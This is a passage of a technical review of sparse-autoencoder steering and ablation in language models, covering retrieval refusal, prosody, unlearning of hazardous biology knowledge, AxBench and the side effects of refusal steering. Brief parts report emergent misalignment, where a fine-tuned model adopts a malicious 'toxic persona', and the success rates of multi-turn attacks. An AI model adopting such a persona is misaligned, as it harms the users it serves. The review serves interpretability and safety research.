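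For an operator who can retrain the model, further training is a simpler option. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues further trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code. After 35 steps on little more than a hundred examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned.

### A choice between sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system supplies a language model with documents along with the user's question. The model may then have to choose between a document and its own memory, or decide whether to answer at all. In *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to control both choices in Llama-3.1-8B with one latent at a time.

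One of their examples is the question of which company used Saint Helena as an important port. The model has learned the right answer, the East India Company. An irrelevant document mentions the Royal Mail Ship that used to serve the island, so a model that relies on the document gives that as its answer.

To find useful latents, they compared how often each one was active at the last prompt token under each of the two behaviours. If a latent is active in 70% of refusals and 20% of answers, its score for refusal is $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. They tested latents whose scores had an absolute value above 0.3, and the top few in layers with fewer than three such latents. Each edit added between 1 and 80 times the latent's decoder direction. They chose the best multiplier for each latent on 100 examples and tested it on 300 others. For comparison, they steered with an equal number of random latents from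 the same layer.

The selected latents beat the random ones in all four tests. Many of them nearly always made the model use the document instead of its memory or a refusal. Some also changed more than 90% of answers into refusals. Making the model answer from memory instead of the document was harder. The latents worked about as well in the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, and average success stayed at roughly 80% or above when the number of documents rose from one to five.

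Xin and colleagues then tested a prompt that told the model to reply "NULL", instead of the original "Unknown", if the document did not contain the answer. Some latents from layers up to the 19th still made the model refuse, but the success rate of those from later layers fell to about zero. The later latents had been promoting the word "unknown" and had little to do with the decision to refuse. The original test could not have revealed this, because saying "Unknown" counted as success.

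Successful control did not always mean better answers. An edit that replaced a refusal with words from an irrelevant document counted as a success, even though refusing was the right response. A fixed dose for each latent is the same whether or not a particular document is trustworthy. *The Mechanics of Interference*, by Giannetti, Trappolini and colleagues, addresses misleading documents more directly by treating latent correction as a constrained optimisation problem. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, by Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025), also uses SAEs to steer whether a model relies on the document or its memory.

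Xin and colleagues amplified a latent in all four main tests. To stop refusals, for example, they raised a latent that is active when the model answers, instead of lowering one that is active when it refuses. The results are therefore strong evidence that single latents can push the model towards either answering or refusing, but not that any of them is necessary for that choice.

### Tone of voice

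Amplification can work even on information that the model was not using. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) studied prosody, the pitch, timing and loudness of speech, in four models that take audio and answer in text. In the recordings, similar words could be a question or a statement, or could sound happy or sad, or neutral or angry. The models often represented the right category in their later layers but did not give it as the answer. DeSTA2.5-Audio labelled every recording a statement unless the text prompt stated the cue.

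Peng and Nuchged trained an SAE for each model at the layer where the category was easiest to read. They ranked latents by their estimated effect on the answer and took the smallest set that accounted for 95% of the total estimated effect. This set had 33 to 102 latents, depending on the model and the contrast. At the token where the model gives its answer, they shifted these latents towards their usual pattern for one category, such as "question" or "angry". They increased the strength of the shift until recall, the share of recordings in that category that the model labels correctly, stopped rising.

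| Contrast (category counted) | Qwen2.5-Omni | Phi-4-multimodal | Audio-Flamingo-3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or statement (question) | 46% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 63% → 100% | 3% → 100% |
| Neutral or angry, acted speech (angry) | 17% → 100% | 33% → 100% | 97% → 100% | not tested |
| Neutral or angry, second collection (angry) | 12% → 100% | 9% → 78% | 57% → 100% | 59% → 100% |

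The first figure in each pair is for the unedited reconstruction. Counting the contrast between happy and sad speech, the edit brought recall to at least 99% in 17 of 18 cases, and the exception was the 78% in the table.

These figures make the control look better than it was. A model that labels everything a question has 100% recall for questions but gets every statement wrong. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that the recovery is a bias towards one answer rather than a restored ability to tell the two apart. When they pushed activations far enough along the difference between the two categories' averages, the model also changed its label for some recordings from the other category. That simpler edit, which needs no SAE, brought recall to its maximum in 15 of the 18 cases.

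DeSTA's result on questions shows why amplification cannot substitute for ablation. Its latents distinguished questions from statements, and changing them could alter the model's answer. But the unedited model almost never answered "question", so ablation could have removed very little of that behaviour.

### Hazardous knowledge

Knowledge removal, or unlearning, is a harder test because one body of knowledge supports answers to many different questions. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, made an early attempt on two small Google models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B. They used multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for Gemma-2B.

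Their first experiment used one latent in Gemma-2B and one question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The latent is active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, and it activated strongly on the correct option, A. Whenever the latent was active, they clamped it to a fixed value.

| Clamped value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | No noticeable change, A above 99% |
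| 0 to −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less probable and C more probable |
| About −18 to −20 | C above 99% |

The model's accuracy on unrelated exam questions did not fall until the clamp went below −30. The latent never exceeded 10.88 on the benchmark, so clamping it to −20 is a much larger edit than ablating it and puts it far outside its natural range.

The edit also seems to have replaced the right answer with a wrong one, at least in the original ordering of the options. If it had only erased the answer, the model should have guessed, but it chose C with near certainty. However, when Farrell and colleagues reordered the options, the edited model got 19 of the 24 versions wrong, close to the 18 expected from guessing.

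Farrell and colleagues concluded that zero ablation is ineffective and negative values are necessary. The experiment they cite tested only one latent on one question, so the conclusion is broader than the evidence. Other latents may also have carried the relevant biology, in which case zero-ablating them all together might have worked. As a control, Farrell and colleagues gave the same treatment to random latents active on the question. Some of these changed nothing, and others changed the answer but caused large side effects.

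To remove knowledge more widely, they edited 10, 20 or 50 latents at once in Gemma-2-2B. They discarded latents often active on Wikipedia text, kept those most often active on text about bioweapons, and clamped these to values from −1 to −100. They compared the results with RMU, a fine-tuning method that alters the model's activations on hazardous text while keeping those on ordinary text nearly unchanged.

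Clamping latents and RMU could both reduce accuracy on the hazardous questions to similar levels. Clamping lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but it seemed to harm the prediction of ordinary web text less. Editing 10 latents harmed text prediction less than editing 20 or 50, and using more latents did not clearly help on the exam questions. After RMU, Gemma-2B chose option A on 62% of questions, compared with 25% before, so part of its lower score may come from a bias towards answering A.

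Another control tested whether the latents' directions mattered, since the edit might have worked by detecting biology and then disrupting the model with any large vector. Farrell and colleagues kept the original latents as detectors, but whenever one was active, they clamped a randomly chosen latent instead. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less knowledge and damaged text prediction more, so the directions mattered there. In Gemma-2B, the random directions worked just as well. The edit's success in that model may therefore depend more on where it applies than on what the latent's decoder direction represents.

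### Later attempts at unlearning

Part of the damage comes from clamping a latent wherever it is active. The latent in the bat question responds to adaptation and natural selection, which also appear in harmless biology. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) replaces this fixed rule with one that depends on context, and reports that SAE-based unlearning can then be effective. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also argues for conditional clamping. The success of these methods depends partly on how well they recognise hazardous contexts. They could protect harmless text better but still miss a dangerous request phrased in an unusual way.

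Clamping also leaves the knowledge in the weights. That may be acceptable when users reach the model only through a company's servers, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit. *CRISP* (2025) tries to make the change permanent. It selects latents that are more active on unwanted text than on text the model should still handle well, then trains the model to suppress those latents on the unwanted text.

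CRISP is therefore a different kind of test from an ablation. Training can change many weights and can lower a latent's activation in more than one way, so a loss of knowledge afterwards would not show that the selected latents had represented it. The model might also learn to keep those activations low while representing the same knowledge in other directions. Checking this requires testing the model's answers in new forms as well as measuring the latents.

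Farrell and colleagues suggested that wider SAEs, with more specific latents, might reduce side effects. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) examines SAE width. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) instead uses contrastive SAEs to make unlearning more selective.

### Where zero ablation is too weak

The experiments used different edits on different behaviours, so most of the possible comparisons are missing. The word-matching task in the table is Hoang and colleagues' in-context learning test.

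| Behaviour | Latents edited together | Set to zero | Pushed down, often below zero | Raised or moved towards a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using gender to predict profession | 55 | Mostly removed | – | – |
| Word-matching task | 9 | Mostly removed | – | – |
| Emergent misalignment | 1 | – | Removed by some latents | Caused by some latents |
| Using a document or refusing | 1 | – | – | Caused, often nearly always |
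| Reporting tone of voice | 33–102 | – | – | Biased towards one answer |
| One biology question | 1 | No effect | Wrong answer | – |
| Hazardous biology in general | 10–50 | – | Reduced, with side effects | – |

Changing a single latent was enough to control which of two ways a model answered and, in some models, whether it adopted a malicious persona. In both cases, the researchers usually pushed the model towards a new behaviour or set the latent well outside its natural range. As in the film recommender, one large change to a latent can decide the outcome, but zero ablation has to remove every important contribution to the behaviour. That would explain why zero ablation worked on groups of latents and failed on the single biology latent.

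How researchers choose latents probably matters too. SHIFT selects them by the estimated effect of setting them to zero, so zero ablation ought to work on them. Farrell and colleagues chose theirs by subject matter and activity, neither of which shows that the model depends on a latent. But selection by effect cannot be the whole explanation, because Hoang and colleagues also chose their nine latents by activity.

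SHIFT and the prosody study might have needed fewer latents than the table lists. SHIFT ablated every latent that looked irrelevant, and the prosody study used a fixed cut-off of 95% of the estimated effect. The strongest evidence that a behaviour needs many latents would come from ablating them one by one and then in growing groups, with matched controls at each size. A simpler experiment is also missing for emergent misalignment. Bad training raised the activity of the persona latents, and setting them to zero in the misaligned models would show how much of the malicious behaviour depends on that activity.

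## Does a clear label make a latent a good control?

Most labels describe what activates a latent, not what it does to the output. These can differ because the encoder's weights determine when the latent is active, while its effect depends on its decoder direction and how later layers respond to that direction.

### Latents that detect and latents that promote

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give an example of each role from Google's Gemma 2 models. A latent in layer 8 detects the word "primary". When they raised it while the model continued "She saw a", the model wrote ordinary sentences at low and medium strengths, but at a high strength it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 promotes the word "hair". At the best strength, the model wrote of "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", and at a high strength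 it only repeated "hair".

The "primary" latent affects the output through the model's reaction to the word. Ablating a detector like this should stop the model from reacting to something in its input, as in the experiment that removed gender cues from a classifier of professors and nurses. Keeping a word out of the model's own text should require ablating the latents that promote it. Arad and colleagues only raised latents' activations, so they didn't test these predictions about ablation.

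To measure the two roles, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction favours most. They find these by applying the model's final step, which turns an activation into a score for every token, to the decoder direction itself. The input score compares this list $L$ with $T$, the tokens on which the latent is most active:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the largest activation value of any latent on that prompt. They then take the token in $L$ that ranks highest as the next token. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the score is the change in

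$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

between the unedited and the edited run. A token far down the ranking has a tiny probability anyway, so the output score is close to the probability that the edit gives to the best listed token. The "primary" latent has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" latent has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

Across 100 random latents from each layer, input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores were high in the last third. The layers in between scored low on both. Few latents scored high on both, and those few tended to promote words that usually accompany a particular word. For example, raising a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

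Arad and colleagues then counted how many listed tokens appeared in steered texts. The average was 0.5–0.6 per text for all latents and 1.1–1.4 for latents with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding latents at random made no significant difference. Part of this gain comes from the method, which uses the same list of tokens to select latents and to measure success. The output score also seems likely to miss latents for a tone or an attitude, because these may not make any particular word more likely.

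### AxBench

A harder test is whether a reader would recognise the concept in the steered text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to compare SAEs with simpler methods. The model must answer an ordinary instruction while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The benchmark takes 500 concepts from existing labels of SAE latents for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B.

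A language model acts as judge and gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer scored 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets 0, so a model that can write only about the bridge fails. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others.

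For the prompting baseline, a language model writes a prompt for each concept, and this prompt goes before the instruction. The fine-tuning baselines train on example answers that contain the concept. The difference-of-means method adds the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept.

| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text before the instruction | 0.894 |
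| LoReFT | Activations, within a small trained subspace | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | The weights, through small trained additions | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Activations, along one computed direction | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by label | Activations, along a decoder direction | 0.165 |
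| SAE, latent chosen by detection | Activations, along a decoder direction | 0.157 |

SAEs did far worse than prompting and fine-tuning, but only modestly worse than difference of means, which won on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. In the later layer of Gemma-2-9B, difference of means scored 0.158 and SAEs scored 0.140. SAEs beat linear-probe directions, which scored 0.098, whereas in the film recommender, probes and latents had controlled genres about equally well.

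The last row of the table is the most relevant to labels. Wu and colleagues used the training examples, rather than the existing label, to find the latent that best distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it. This improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but steering became slightly worse.

AxBench only tests adding a concept to a model's output. A latent that fails this test might still be necessary for the model's normal use of the concept, so the benchmark cannot show whether ablating it would work.

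### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had steered with poorly chosen latents. They repeated its test on Gemma-2-9B and discarded latents with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
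| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that compares their selected latents with AxBench's published scores. Selection multiplied the score from their own unselected run by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The rest of the difference arose because their unselected run already scored higher than AxBench's published results, which they suggest may be due to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge.

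Discarding a latent also discards its concept, so the averages for selected latents cover only the remaining concepts, while the prompting average covers every concept. The output score does find latents that steer better than average, but it doesn't help an operator whose concept belongs to a discarded latent.

### Ninety SAEs compared

If readable latents make good controls, SAEs with more readable latents should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 30 SAEs for each of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B). The SAEs covered five architectures (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated) at six sparsity levels, from about 50 to 820 active latents per token.

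Wang and colleagues measured interpretability by how often a language model's description of a latent correctly predicted whether a new text would activate it. They measured steering by applying AxBench's procedure to 100 labelled latents from each SAE.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is roughly the share of SAE pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The coefficient was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and was not statistically significant at any of the other five sparsity levels. But each level had only 15 SAEs, so the test could have missed a moderate link.

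Wang and colleagues proposed another way of selecting latents. They raise a latent and measure how much the log-probability of the most likely next token changes, whichever token that is. For example, if the top probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the log-probability falls by $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. Latents that cause large changes in either direction are candidates for steering.

| Selection of latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
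|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| By output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| By change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new method outperformed output-score selection by 41%, 37% and 13%. The paper's headline figure of 52.52% is larger because it is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected latents. Some of the advantage may be luck, since the researchers tried several groups of latents and kept the one that steered best for each SAE.

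After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.22), indistinguishable from zero. The paper also reports that the correlation can become negative, but none of the negative subgroup correlations is significant. Among TopK SAEs, the correlation was still 0.47.

The fall is less surprising given that Wang and colleagues recalculated steering for the selected latents only, while the interpretability score still described the whole SAE. Average interpretability is therefore a poor guide to which SAE to use for steering. This comparison of whole SAEs does not show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE are the better controls.

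### Better labels

Wu and colleagues had suspected that the labels were the problem. AxBench's labels came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, whose automatic descriptions often name a single token and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced them with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums.

The researchers counted a latent as present in a post if it was active on more than a set share of the tokens. A latent matched a tag well if it was present in most posts with the tag and in few others. After removing rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches. They then steered Gemma-2-9B by clamping one latent at a time.

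On several forums, these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. When scored only on whether the concept was present, they nearly matched prompting. Leaving out the output score made little difference, so labels based only on detection were enough to identify effective controls.

This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, who concluded that a latent's activity is a poor guide to how well it steers. The findings may differ because the two studies looked for different kinds of activity. A latent that is active throughout posts about baseball probably represents the topic, while high input scores identify latents tied to particular words.

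The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting did better on the Stack Exchange tags than on those concepts, which suggests the tags were easier. Both the choice of latents and the wording of the labels mattered. When Jørgensen and Hansen went back to the Neuronpedia labels, the latents they had selected still steered better than random ones.

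### Several latents at once

A concept may also need more than one latent, but adding latents does not always help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that none of the ranking methods it tested improved steadily as the number of top-ranked latents grew, because weak or counterproductive latents began to outweigh the useful ones. Replacing the lower half of a top-ranked group with random latents of similar rank sometimes gave better results, so ranking latents individually can miss the best combination.

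Other methods calculate the combination. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) adjusts latents' values by gradient ascent. It used AxBench's scoring on six types of answer, based on a scheme teachers use to classify learning goals, and its method scored highest on five. For "understand", the method scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for similar optimisation without an SAE and 0.752 for a method related to difference of means. For "evaluate", it led optimisation without an SAE by only 0.010. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the optimisation.

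Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered models to generate one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. The method records how often each latent is active in at least 10,000 example questions of each kind. It then calculates which combination of latents would bring these frequencies closest to those of the target kind, excluding latents that would move them too far from the frequencies for questions in general.

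Steering with 100 latents in Gemma-2-9B beat a direct instruction in the prompt for five of the seven kinds. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because Morise reports steering's best result over a range of strengths, while the prompt had no strength to adjust. The method does not use the latents' labels. It uses the SAE as a convenient set of coordinates, so its success is not evidence that readable latents make good controls.

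### The newest results on the benchmark

Since 2025, methods that train a direction for steering have scored higher than prompting on AxBench. A-PSR, introduced in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), set the record. It learns one direction per layer and a rule for how strongly to apply it at each token, so that the model's activations change as they would under a steering prompt. The table compares methods at layer 20.

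| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| HyperSteer (a second network produces the direction) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS (one direction, trained on pairs of answers) | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE, latent chosen by label | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The prompting baseline seems stable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) tested it again on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079.

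RePS is the most useful comparison for SAEs because it also steers along a single direction at a single layer, yet it scored at least four times as high. SAE steering therefore does poorly on this benchmark mainly because of the directions it uses. RePS trains its direction on the desired answers, while an SAE learns its directions only to reconstruct activations. Even the best selected latents of Arad and colleagues scored 0.546 on an easier subset of concepts, well below RePS.

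The lead over prompting depends on what the score includes. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on AxBench-style concepts and added tests of knowledge, reasoning, safety and other abilities. No method that edits activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage on average across those tests. Methods that do not train their directions for steering, including SAEs, generally had the worst balance between expressing the concept and avoiding damage. On Gemma-2-2B, neither SAE method improved AxBench's overall score by as much as 0.1 in English, so Yang and colleagues left both out of their table on other languages.

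### Finding causes and showing the change

An operator who already knows which concept to add will usually do better with a prompt or a trained direction. An SAE can still help when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Wu and colleagues point out that supervised methods need the concept to be specified beforehand. AxBench supplies the concept to every method, so it cannot measure this advantage of SAEs.

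The classifier of professors and nurses provides the best evidence that a clear label makes a latent a good control. A difference-of-means vector between the two professions would have mixed gender with profession, whereas people could identify the gender latents by inspecting them. But the researchers had built the gender cue into the data, so the experiment shows that the method can work but doesn't show that it uncovers causes nobody suspected.

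The "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o is closer to a real discovery, because researchers found it without needing examples of toxic characters. The SAE may not have been necessary for control alone, since a direction computed without one also controlled behaviour in other models.

An SAE can also show what an edit changed. A record that someone clamped one latent to a given value at every token is short and exact, but it is informative only if the label describes the latent's effect. Jørgensen and Hansen consider steering a good way to check this. If raising a "baseball" latent brings baseball into answers on other topics, the label reflects more than a quirk of the posts that produced it. They regard steering as "controlled damage" and therefore less useful in production than in research. Their high scores for concept presence are the main evidence that labels can pass this check, at least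 for the latents that best match a tag.

But passing one test does not prove that a latent's label is right. Some refusal latents in Llama-3.1-8B stopped working when the researchers changed the word the model had to use to refuse.

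## What else changes when a language model's latents are edited, and why?

A latent can be a poor control even when editing it changes the behaviour its label describes, because the same edit may also change other behaviour. Refusal is a good test of this because an operator wants a model to refuse harmful requests more often, but also to answer harmless ones as before and keep its knowledge.

### The cost of steering refusal

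O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 latents that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped the activations of candidate latents to 12 on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a benchmark that includes prompts written to trick a model, and chose the latent that raised refusals of harmful prompts most strongly and consistently.

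The main tests clamped this latent to 10 or 12 and kept the reconstruction error. The table also shows the effect of a system prompt telling the model to consider safety before responding. XSTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

| Measure | Unedited | System prompt | Clamp to 10 | Clamp to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
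| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping the latent to 10 raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts by 32 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. Clamping therefore made the model refuse more often in general, without making it better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 added 5 points on the harmful prompts but 28 on the harmless ones.

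Unlike the needless refusals, the losses on MMLU and GSM8K have no connection to the latent's label. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. The model got more questions wrong in every MMLU category, including mathematics. At a clamp of 12, it scored 36% on questions with four options, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and it picked option C much more often than the others.

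To test whether refusal was a special case, the researchers raised a latent for Western philosophy instead. Accuracy could fall even further than with the refusal latent, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They compared only one such latent, but the result suggests that the damage does not come from a conflict between safety and ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal latent to 2.5 gave a better trade-off. Refusals rose from 59.8% to 80.0% on harmful WildGuard prompts and from 3.1% to 11.9% on harmless ones, but MMLU accuracy still fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

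Researchers have also found that steering along directions unrelated to refusal can weaken a model's refusals. An operator who edits a latent for another purpose therefore needs to retest the model's safety behaviour.

### Biases that the label did not name

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure such effects across many latents. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 latents, MMLU accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

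Even within this range, the effects often went beyond the latent's label. Moving a "gender bias awareness" latent from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10%, but raised its age-bias score more, by 13%. The increase in gender bias was also surprising if "awareness" is taken to imply less bias. The latent was active on discussions of gender bias, but that alone doesn't determine whether increasing it makes the model's answers more or less biased.

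Editing a latent for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. Editing a latent specifically about immigration changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Raising either the "neutrality and impartiality" latent or the "multiple perspectives and balance" latent tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested, although the neutrality latent may have slightly lowered accuracy on the bias questions.

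These measurements are noisy, because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from ten samples. They also steered the model as it read the question, which may have changed how it understood the question as well as how it answered. Since all 29 latents concerned bias or politics, the tests don't show how much steering a latent on an unrelated subject would have changed the same scores. In a small trial, prompts about abortion and immigration had side effects comparable to those of steering. Some of the links between topics may therefore come from the model rather than the SAE.

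More recent work also scores edits on selectivity. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million activations and ran standard editing tests on each. One test ablates latents tied to one class and checks whether a classifier's results for other classes stay the same. Another changes one attribute of an entity and checks whether its other attributes survive. Scores on the first test hardly depended on the amount of training data, and scores on the second rose and fell without a clear trend. Unlearning scores varied most, and they depended on the SAE's architecture and sparsity as well as on the data. Training an SAE on more data therefore does not reliably reduce side effects.

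### Overlapping directions

The simplest cause of side effects is that the decoder directions of different latents can overlap. In the earlier example, an SAE has two latents with decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and their values are 2 and 1 for the activation $(2.7, 0.9)$. Ablating the second latent subtracts $(0.6, 0.8)$ and leaves $(2.1, 0.1)$. The edit doesn't change the first latent's value, but it reduces the component along that latent's direction from 2.7 to 2.1. A later layer that uses this direction will respond as if the first concept had become weaker.

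In general, changing latent $i$ from $z_i$ to $c$ changes the component along another latent's direction $d_j$ by

$$(c - z_i)\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

where both directions have length one. The side effect grows in proportion to the overlap and to the size of the edit.

Overlap also makes an ablation incomplete. The original activation has a component of $2.7 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 2.34$ along the second direction, and 1.34 remains after the ablation. Of this, 1.2 comes from the first latent and the rest from the reconstruction error. An operator could protect the first direction by subtracting only the part of the second that is perpendicular to it, $(0, 0.8)$. This would keep the component along the first direction at 2.7, but it would remove less of the unwanted concept, leaving 1.70 along the second direction.

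*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a layer may carry more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, so some feature directions must then overlap. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. With that much overlap, ablating a latent with a value of 5 would change the activation along another direction by only 0.1, but raising the latent from 0 to 100 would change it by 2, with similar changes along thousands of other directions.

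Latents for related concepts can overlap much more. In Templeton and colleagues' SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents with decoder directions closest to the Golden Gate Bridge latent's included those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that such latents are compounds that share a component for the region. If they are right, ablating the bridge latent also removes part of the model's representation of San Francisco.

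Their data suggest that this kind of overlap depends on the SAE. Among latents for words beginning with "a" plus a particular second letter, the median cosine between directions was 0.144 in an SAE with about 33,000 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,000. Overlap might also explain why the anti-abortion latent affected answers on immigration. Comparing the decoder directions for the two topics would be a simple first check, though later layers could link the topics even if the directions were at right angles.

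### One concept divided among several latents

An ablation can also miss part of its target when the SAE has divided a concept among several latents. In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small SAE gets several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Ablating only one of them would affect only some of the words that begin with the letter. An operator who inspects the latents can find the split and ablate both.

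Absorption is harder to notice. In another of the Gemma-2-2B SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most words beginning with "s" and looked like a "starts with S" latent, but it did not activate on "short". A different latent activated on all spellings of "short", and its decoder direction included a small "starts with S" component. This decoder direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much in that direction.

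Ablation confirmed that the model used this contribution. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", ablating the "short" latent had a far larger effect than ablating any other. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared.

SAE training encourages this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions at right angles, $a$ and $b$, each of length one, and the activation for the word "short" is $a + b$. Two latents, one for each direction, can reconstruct it with values of 1 each, which sum to 2 in an L1 penalty. A single latent that points along $a + b$ gives the same reconstruction with a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so it needs fewer active latents and has a smaller penalty. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy SAE with four known features. The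 SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the more general latent stopped responding whenever the two occurred together.

Ablating the "starts with S" latent has no effect on "short", because the latent's value there is already zero. Ablating the "short" latent removes the word's first letter along with the word. Clamping the "starts with S" latent to −1 would turn $a + b$ into $b$, as intended. But on an ordinary "s" word, where the latent's value is 1, the same clamp would overshoot and leave $-a$. This may partly explain why negative clamps succeed where zero ablation fails, and why they do more damage.

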